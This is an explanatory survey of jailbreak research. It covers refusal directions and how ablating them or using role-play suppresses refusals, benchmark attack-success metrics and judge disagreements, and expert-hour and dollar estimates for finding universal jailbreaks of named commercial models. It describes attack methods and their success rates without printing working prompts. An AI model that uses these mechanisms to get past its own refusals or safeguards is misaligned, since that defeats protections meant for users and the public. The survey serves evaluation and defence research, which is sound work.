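A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which changes from layer to layer. The list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations separately for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and took the difference between the two averages as a candidate "refusal direction". They then removed that direction from everything the model computed, as if flattening a map by setting every north–south coordinate to zero.

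When the researchers removed the direction from 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless ones. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction left most other abilities intact. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

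The rate of harmful answers after removing the direction varied between models. On 159 standard requests, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba gave harmful answers 78% of the time with the direction removed, compared with 8.5% when the researchers asked the unaltered model directly. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave harmful answers 63% of the time with the direction removed, but only 4% when it also had its default safety instructions.

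A prompt can also suppress the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues took one computed string that made a 1.8-billion-parameter model comply and added it to 128 harmful instructions. Activations along the refusal direction fell to about the level for harmless instructions, while random strings of the same length made little difference. Attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the added string. The experiment tested one string in one very small model, so other jailbreaks may work differently.

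Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of up to five independent directions in models from three families, and any mixture of the directions in a set could control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) separated 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a different direction for each. Yet strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. A developer who simply strengthened one of them to make a model safer would therefore also make it less useful.

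*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) proposes a different fix. The method removes the refusal direction at random during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway, so that refusal no longer depends on that one fragile direction.

### Registering harm and answering anyway

Arditi and colleagues left open whether the refusal direction represents refusal or harm. Zhao and colleagues later separated the two in experiments described in *Minionese* (2026). They found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction intact.

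Other jailbreaks do hide the harm. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks weakened the harmfulness signal in most of the models it tested, although the prompts that weakened it most were not the most successful. *HARC* (2026) found that, among three well-known attacks, a role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, another did roughly the reverse, and one that disguised requests as computer code suppressed both. *HARC* proposes training that ties the two signals together, so that the harmfulness signal also triggers refusal. That should help most against attacks like the role-play one, because the harmfulness signal can't trigger refusal if a disguise has removed it.

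In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied role-play in four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. With role-play prompts, the models' refusal rates fell from 41–99% to 0–10%. For three of the models, the role-play prompts also left out a standard opening instruction, so role-play may not account for the whole fall.

They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured how far apart the two were in the model's activations. They then expressed the gap under role-play as a fraction of the gap without it. In cases where role-play had overturned a refusal, the distinction between harmful and harmless was mostly intact where the model read the request, with 0.75 to 0.80 of the gap remaining, but it had mostly faded by the last tokens before the answer, where only 0.09 to 0.14 remained. In cases where the model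 still refused, 0.26 to 0.30 of the gap remained at those last tokens.

When Chowdhury and colleagues restored the missing difference at that point, the models began refusing again, in some settings every time. This is good evidence that the fading helps cause the failure, though they built and tested these edits on the same requests. Such edits are not yet a usable repair because, on requests they had held back, one that cancelled the effect of the fictional scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 percentage points in Llama and 87 in Gemma.

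Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, can lose a refusal at a similar point. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, and applied it at each step of the model's reasoning about harmful requests. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose to a level typical of well-aligned models, stayed there for a while, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff.

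The researchers trained the classifier on activations from the end of a text, so its scores in the middle of the reasoning are less certain. A second experiment supports their account. They traced much of the drop to a small number of attention heads, and switching off 3% of the heads reduced the share of harmful answers to below 10%.

The cliff also suggested that a model whose activations already favour refusal for most of its reasoning may need only a few training examples to learn to carry the refusal through. From about 40,000 safety-training examples, Yin and colleagues chose the 700 with the steepest drop and trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on them. Harmful answers to one set of plainly worded requests fell from about 32% to between 3% and 5%. On a second set, which included deceptive prompts, they fell from 19% for one model and 38% for the other to 6% for both. Training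 on all 40,000 examples reduced harmful answers slightly further, to between 1% and 2.5%, but the models lost a little more of their general knowledge.

### Whether the findings carry over to stronger models

Nearly everything known about activity inside these models comes from open-weight ones, most with 20 billion parameters or fewer. Arditi and colleagues studied some of the largest of those, but they warn that their finding may not hold for bigger models or for the best proprietary ones. Outside researchers cannot easily check whether it holds in proprietary models, because companies do not usually give them access to the activations they need.

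A larger model can be more or less vulnerable than a smaller one, depending on the attack. In Wei and colleagues' tests, a popular role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4, but encoded requests succeeded about ten times as often with GPT-4 as with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training also matters, since Yin and colleagues found little or no refusal cliff in some reasoning models, including versions of Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen3. A refusal cliff in one 7-billion-parameter model is therefore poor evidence of one in another company's product.

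The evidence for competing objectives and mismatched generalisation is stronger, because Wei and colleagues demonstrated both in the leading closed models of 2023. Those models are now several generations old, and the researchers could only infer the causes from the models' behaviour. Two of the repairs have worked in large commercial models: answer-matching consistency training in Gemini 2.5 Flash and safe completions in GPT-5. The evidence for deeper refusals and for repairing the refusal cliff comes from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a developer would have to repeat those experiments on its own model before relying on either repair.

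## Benchmark tests of how often jailbreaks succeed

Researchers compare attacks and models with benchmarks, standard tests that use the same list of harmful requests each time. The percentage of attacks that succeed depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets and on who decides whether an answer was harmful, though people often quote it as a measure of how unsafe a model is.

### How a benchmark works

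A benchmark starts with a list of requests that a model ought to refuse. An attack turns each request into one or more prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge decides whether each answer counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a simple rule or another model. The usual formula is

attack success rate = (requests with at least one answer that the judge counts as a success) / (all requests tested).

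If an attack succeeds on 12 of 50 requests, its success rate is 24%. Some studies divide by the number of attempts instead, so a request attacked in six ways counts six times.

HarmBench, one of the most widely used benchmarks, covers 510 harmful behaviours and 33 models. It uses only single prompts with single answers, as Conley and Chang (2026) point out in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco. The benchmark therefore does not test what happens when an attacker continues the conversation after a refusal.

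### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts. If it is tried 90 times, the chance of at least one success is about 60%. Two benchmarks could therefore report success rates of 1% and 60% for the same attack on the same model, if one allows a single attempt and the other counts any success in 90.

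The formula overstates the effect when some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but 90 attempts at each request succeed on only 42% of the requests, and more attempts can never raise the rate above 50%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how repeating a request affected a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using 50 plainly worded harmful requests and no jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their three judges found any successes. With 100 answers per request, the success rate was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the judge. One of the researchers also read the answers and, using an informal standard, estimated the rate at about 42%. At least for a small model from 2023, a single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model will keep refusing.

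A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful has about a 60% chance of recording at least one successful jailbreak in 90 attempts, even if the model never says anything harmful. A benchmark that allows more attempts therefore needs a more accurate judge.

The number of answers collected per request can also change which attack looks best. On Vicuna, another small open-weight model, an attack that used a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, while an attack that repeatedly reworded the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five answers per request, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66% of requests and the rewording attack on 16%. They also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers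 may not explain the whole reversal.

### How the choice of judge changes the result

In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Alibaba's Qwen3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and scored the answers with three automatic judges. The first, keyword matching, counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of common refusals. The second is a classifier that other researchers trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The third is a larger Qwen3 model that follows the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024.

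StrongREJECT was designed to give low scores to answers that comply without providing anything useful. The judge decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific it is (s) and how convincing it is (c), each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8.

A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 7/8, or about 0.88. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes, so an answer rated 3 on both scales, which scores exactly 0.5, did not count.

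Each percentage below covers 150 cases, from 50 requests put to each of the three models.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rewording by an attacking model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewording by the target model itself | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Computed string | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
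| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Prompt evolved by automated search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Of the eight attacks, translation ranked first under two of the judges and last under the third. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final answers to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such an answer as a jailbreak because it contains no refusal phrase.

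The judges differ in more than strictness. The classifier counted no successes for the fictional scenario, while the Qwen3 judge counted 56. Without a set of answers labelled by people, nobody can tell how often each judge was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the Qwen3 judge, and some of their attacks used the same model to choose or improve prompts, which may have favoured those attacks. They also ran the full experiment only once. The low score for translation is still credible, because reading the answers revealed an obvious reason for it.

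Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 250 prompts each. A rule that looked for refusal phrases put the jailbreak success rate at 41% for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 17% for the older Llama 3. The gap was misleading because the rule recognised only straight apostrophes, so it counted refusals written with curly ones as successes, including at least 49 of Llama 3.1's 250 answers. A judge that assessed the content of the answers put the rates at 18% for Llama 3.1 and 17% for Llama 3.

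Their content judge, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, also distinguished fully harmful answers from partly harmful ones, which had heavy caveats or lacked detail. Across the seven models, 29.1% of answers were at least partly harmful, but only 2.6% were fully harmful. For requests disguised by encodings and similar methods, the figures were 62.3% and 7.1%. A journalist could accurately report either figure in each pair. These figures may be too high, because a non-expert who labelled some of the answers found much less harm than the judge did.

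### Whether a jailbroken answer is useful

Jailbroken answers often contain text that has little to do with the request, such as the story in which the attacker embedded it, and this text can mislead a judge. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, built a system that removes it first. The system splits an answer into pieces, selects those that bear on the original request, and scores the selection:

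quality = relevance − β × (1 − conciseness).

Relevance and conciseness run from 0 to 1, and β sets the penalty for padding. With β at 0.5, a selection with relevance 0.9 and conciseness 0.6 scores 0.7. Raising conciseness to 0.9 without losing relevant material would increase the score to 0.85. The system revises the selection until the score stops improving or it reaches the maximum number of rounds. The final judge sees only the selected text.

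To test JailMeter, the researchers collected answers that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, gave to jailbreak prompts. They discarded those with standard refusal phrases, which are easy to classify, and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. JailMeter's results matched the labels for 321 of these answers (97.27%), and it did much better than the older methods they tried. But the labels recorded whether an answer was complete, clear and on topic, and a wrong answer can be all of these. StrongREJECT has the same limitation, since a judge without the relevant expertise may find false instructions convincing.

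Checking whether instructions for a weapon would work is difficult and may be dangerous. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to refuse questions with known answers, in subjects such as biology and mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and checked whether the answers were correct. They called the loss of accuracy the "jailbreak tax". If a model answers 80% of such questions correctly before it learns to refuse them and 60% when jailbroken, its accuracy has fallen by a quarter, even if the jailbreak's attack success rate is 100%.

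Small losses in accuracy could matter a great deal in long instructions. If each of ten steps independently has a 95% chance of being correct, all ten are correct 60% of the time. At 90%, the figure drops to 35%. However, an attacker who can recognise a mistake may be able to correct it or ask again. Huang and colleagues, who developed JailMeter, also object that questions in easily checked subjects may not represent real malicious requests. The jailbreak tax shows that a model can comply and still give a worse answer than it would have given without the jailbreak, but the size of the loss may be different for a cyberattack than for a mathematics problem.

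### Results for leading commercial models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The 7,826 harmful requests ranged from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child abuse. An open-weight model without safety training wrote the attack prompts. An automatic scorer flagged likely successes, and five models from five companies then judged each one. Franco counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of them agreed it was.

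The tests used two kinds of attack on all three models. One reworded the request persuasively in a single prompt. The other, an adaptive search, tried many prompts and used the model's replies to choose the next ones.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Both attacks combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Share of attempts that received any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
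| Persuasion, only attempts with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Adaptive search, only attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Overall, jailbreaks succeeded least often against Fable 5, partly because it often returned nothing. Among attempts that got a reply, adaptive search succeeded nearly as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, but persuasion still succeeded far less often against Fable 5 than against the other two models.

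More than half of the successful searches against the two Fable models succeeded at the first of at most three steps. If every request had the same small chance of success at each step, about a third would have succeeded at the first. Some requests are therefore probably much easier than others, and extra attempts would add less than a formula that assumes equal chances predicts.

Fixed disguises, such as encodings and standard role-play, now rarely work. Franco made about 47,000 such attempts against each of the two older models and got confirmed harmful answers 0.17% of the time from Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of the time from Fable 5. In 2023, Wei and colleagues succeeded with encoded text on more than a third of their requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that developers have largely fixed this weakness in these models.

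The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is less certain, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 later and with a newer attacking model. A stronger attacker should raise success rates in every category, yet the rate for child-safety requests under adaptive search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. This suggests that the models themselves differ. But nobody has rerun the test on Fable 5 with the newer attacker, so it is unclear how much of the overall increase comes from changing the attacker.

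The judges also disagreed with one another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of the flagged answers, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0%. When Franco required all five judges to confirm an answer, the combined rates fell to 1.4% for Opus 4.8, 0.8% for Fable 5 and 4.1% for Fable 5.1. When one vote was enough, Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1, at 10.4% against 9.9%. Fable 5 had the lowest rate at every threshold, so its first place is more reliable than the order of the other two.

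Franco read a small sample of the confirmed answers and found that about a fifth began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the information. A judge that read only the opening would miss these answers. No one has checked the answers by hand on a large scale, and Franco did not model the filters and monitoring around a finished product.

Cisco's results show that jailbreaks can succeed much more often when spread over a conversation. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models, most of them older than those in Franco's study. They gave each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models. Success rates ranged from 2% to 65% for single prompts and from 8% to 88% for multi-turn attacks.

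| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally resistant to single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 in conversations. All three Amazon models did better in conversations than on single prompts, so a low score on one test does not guarantee a low score on the other. The two Grok results come from the same model, run with and without reasoning before answering. Reasoning seems to have helped considerably in this case.

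These rates are not estimates of how often real attackers succeed, because Cisco deliberately included prompts that had worked well before and tested the models without the extra filters that a finished product may have. The prompts covered profanity and hate speech as well as violence.

In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions. According to the headline, success rates reached 88%. That figure is probably not specific to biological weapons, because it matches the highest rate in Conley and Chang's May report, which came from Grok and covered all topics. The finding about the three chatbots is still important, but how dangerous it is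 depends on whether the information was accurate and went beyond what a textbook contains.

### What a success rate shows about danger

An overall jailbreak success rate can rank models in the wrong order for a particular danger. On Franco's two shared attacks, Fable 5.1 had a higher overall rate than Opus 4.8, but its rate for cybersecurity requests was 1.2%, compared with 9.2% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. A hospital worried about ransomware and a service for vulnerable teenagers could reasonably prefer different models.

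Even if none of 50 randomly chosen requests succeeds, the true success rate for requests of that kind could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Attackers also look for requests and methods that work, rather than choosing them at random.

Most benchmarks also omit a comparison with other sources of information. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) describes a pilot benchmark in which Tech Against Terrorism tried to include one. The pilot collected nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to questions about terrorism, with no follow-up questions and no jailbreak beyond a change in the user's stated purpose. Compliance rose from 17% when the user declared an intention to cause harm to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content of the request was the same.

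Some of that increase may be reasonable, because real researchers ask about terrorism and a helpful model should answer some of their questions. But anyone can claim to be a researcher, so the claim does little to make an answer safer if it would be dangerous in a terrorist's hands. OpenAI developed safe-completion training in response to the same problem.

The averages are weak evidence about the leading closed products, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight. Two of the 27 had had their safety training removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If the averages include these two and every model received the same number of requests, they add about seven percentage points. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations.

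To compare the models' answers with other sources, Tech Against Terrorism had an AI agent run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could find in a similar time. Around a third of the answers gave substantial help beyond those results. This is better evidence of danger than a success rate alone, because it excludes answers that an ordinary search would have supplied. But the test only compares texts, and only trials with people can show whether the better text makes someone more capable of carrying out an attack.

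Judging only the final answer can miss harm done by AI agents, which use tools and remember information over many steps. An agent might, for example, send a malicious message and then give the user a harmless answer. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested defences on two small open-weight models working as agents, and found that a defence could block the unsafe final answer while the agent's planning, memory or use of tools remained unsafe.

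A success rate is most useful for comparing models, or versions of one model, under the same attacks, judge and number of attempts. It can show a developer that a new version has become easier to jailbreak, as Fable 5.1 may have. But the rate doesn't show how much effort each success takes, which the research organisation FAR.AI measures directly. A 5% success rate is a serious weakness if a free program can make thousands of attempts overnight, and a much smaller one if each attempt takes an expert a week.

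## How much time and money it takes to break a model's safeguards

The effort needed to jailbreak a model is a second measure of how easy it is to obtain harmful output. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, records how long its experts take to break each model's safeguards. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, estimates how much money an attacker would spend on an automated search for a jailbreak. Both focus on universal jailbreaks.

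### Expert hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested. The jailbroken systems answered almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

The time needed to break a model's safeguards varied widely. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. The first took an expert ten minutes to break, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

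That comparison involves only two systems, in the field where developers have worked hardest on safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and reported that one model withstood attack for about five hours on biological misuse but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Some companies' latest models took 30 minutes to jailbreak, and others took about five hours. Jailbreaks were therefore getting much harder to find for some models on some subjects, but hardly any harder elsewhere.

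AISI attributes the improvement to what companies spent on safeguards. Using data from a public attack competition, it compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack, and found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to break if its safeguards don't keep up. For example, it may converse in an encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot read. Ball and colleagues used the same kind of gap between a model and its monitor in their proof about filters.

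AISI's 2026 results on OpenAI's models mostly concern cyberattacks. According to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

AISI also tested the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several rounds, and OpenAI repaired the safeguards after each. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some of these got the model to carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

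These testers had help that a real attacker would lack. OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and each classifier's verdict as they worked. They could therefore see which layer had stopped an attempt and concentrate on it, while an ordinary user would know only that the model hadn't answered. An outsider with the same skill would probably need more time, though nobody has published an estimate of how much more.

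OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to jailbreak. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra also did better against attackers that adjust their approach during a conversation, including kinds that OpenAI had not used in training. These tests cover the model without the classifiers around it. They suggest a real improvement but do not measure how many hours an expert would now need to break the safeguards.

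### How FAR.AI prices a universal jailbreak

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested leading closed models in June and July 2026 with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, and the other half made the harmful purpose plain. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75%).

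The researchers built attacks from 67 techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They adapted most of the techniques from published papers, public code and online forums. They tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer. To save money, they first tested each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tested it on 24 new requests, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tested it on the full 72.

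The simplest way to estimate the cost of a universal jailbreak is to divide what the researchers spent on a model by the number they found. Random search found 63 for xAI's Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The per-jailbreak figures imply total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

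A simple average can mislead, because ten successful attacks may be ten versions of the same trick. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend to find just one:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried per success × correction for near-duplicates.

The imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Otherwise, the attacker makes 95 more requests to confirm that the candidate is reliable, for a total of 103. If a share s of candidates passes the first test, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 95s requests per candidate.

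Suppose 5% survive, each attempt costs two cents, and one candidate in 100 is universal. The attacker makes about 13 attempts per candidate, for about 26 cents, and spends about $26 before finding a universal jailbreak. If successful candidates overlap enough to make the correction 2, the cost doubles to about $51. Overlap raises the cost because a random search is less likely to find a single trick than to find one of ten different tricks.

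The estimates from this method were:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | None found | None found |
| Biological | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | None found | None found |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | None found | None found |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | None found | None found |

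An attacker who skipped the quick check and ran every candidate on all 103 requests would pay much more, $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the models stayed the same whichever assumptions the researchers changed, so it is more reliable than the prices.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. The technical results do not support this for biology, where neither random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak of that model.

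Expertise made a much larger difference than any of the assumptions about cost. Of the red-teamer's 500 combinations, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and 231 (46%) were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates for random combinations were 6.3% and 1.8%. Someone with this experience would probably break Grok 4.5 within the first few attempts. None of the red-teamer's combinations was a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

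### What the prices leave out

All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They exclude the skilled work of building one, so Timm and colleagues present them as a comparison between models, not as what a particular criminal would pay. But many attackers do not need a method that works on three-quarters of all requests. A person who wants one answer could stop at the first narrow jailbreak that supplies it.

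Automated judging introduces another error. Three checks rated how fully an answer complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. Compared with human labels for 600 answers, the checks wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones, including a third of those in biology.

If the judge misses a third of successes at random, an attack that works on every biological request will score about 67% on average and usually fall short of the 75% threshold. The judge's errors may therefore partly explain why the biology row is empty. Stronger safeguards are probably also part of the reason, because the same method found ten expert-chosen universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5.

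Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Nikolić and colleagues found in 2025 that a jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate, but the loss now seems small in some leading models. OpenAI tested its best automatically discovered universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol with the blocking switched off. On CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the model solved 83.0% with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. An attacker who gets past the safeguards of such a model can therefore expect nearly its full ability, at least on tasks like these.

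### What it means to find nothing

For the models that it did not break, FAR.AI gives a lower bound of about $14,000 on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The bound comes from the rule of three in statistics. If a share p of random combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 tries would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. So after 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that no more than about three combinations in 1,000 would work. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 333 on average, which FAR.AI estimates would cost $14,200.

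Some attackers will succeed for less than the average cost, however. If three combinations in 1,000 work, about one attacker in ten will find one within the first 35 attempts. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for every model and domain where it found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so readers cannot tell from that figure whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

More importantly, the bound applies only to random search with this toolkit. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to a model's replies because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards. In February 2026 AISI introduced one, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

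The results for GPT-5.5 show how much this exclusion matters. FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations on it and found no universal jailbreak, while AISI's experts developed one in six hours. At $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,000. That bound is plainly not the least that a skilled attacker would have to spend. The two results are compatible, since the organisations attacked in different ways and OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's test.

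The same applies to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had already found universal jailbreaks for it when FAR.AI began testing the model in the week of 13 July. By then OpenAI had worked to block the ones AISI reported, and FAR.AI's testers could not see the safeguards as AISI could. FAR.AI's result is good evidence that cheap, public techniques no longer work on this model, but it is little evidence about people who can invent new ones.

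In August 2026 the security company F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last on its own leaderboard, matching the two ends of FAR.AI's ranking. A later version of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has Grok 4.7 in third place, so the price of breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards may not apply to xAI's newer models.

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its results. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack of the tested kinds can reliably get usable help from it with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. The researchers chose this level because other developers already meet it with defences they have described publicly. A model that passes may still be insecure, but one that fails is vulnerable to attacks that its developer could have stopped with existing methods.

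### What the strongest systems have in common

Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI followed with its ChatGPT Agent in July. All the models on the leaderboard had some safety training, so safety training alone does not explain the difference in their results.

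Anthropic calls its system Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution", a written list of what the system should allow and block. A language model uses the list to write many examples of harmful and harmless requests and answers, including disguised ones, and the developers train classifiers on them. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. To cover a new danger, the developers can change the list and generate new examples.

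In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested the system on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a model. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. People had attacked an early version for an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a fully universal jailbreak, but that version refused far too many harmless requests.

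The extra computation would be a large expense for a company that serves millions of people. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced it in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In their system, a classifier that needs little computation reads every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a second classifier that needs more. The first uses the model's own activations, which the model has to compute anyway. The second reads the request and the answer together, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be dangerous as a reply to a particular question. Together they needed about a fortieth of the computation of a large classifier that read everything, and they refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

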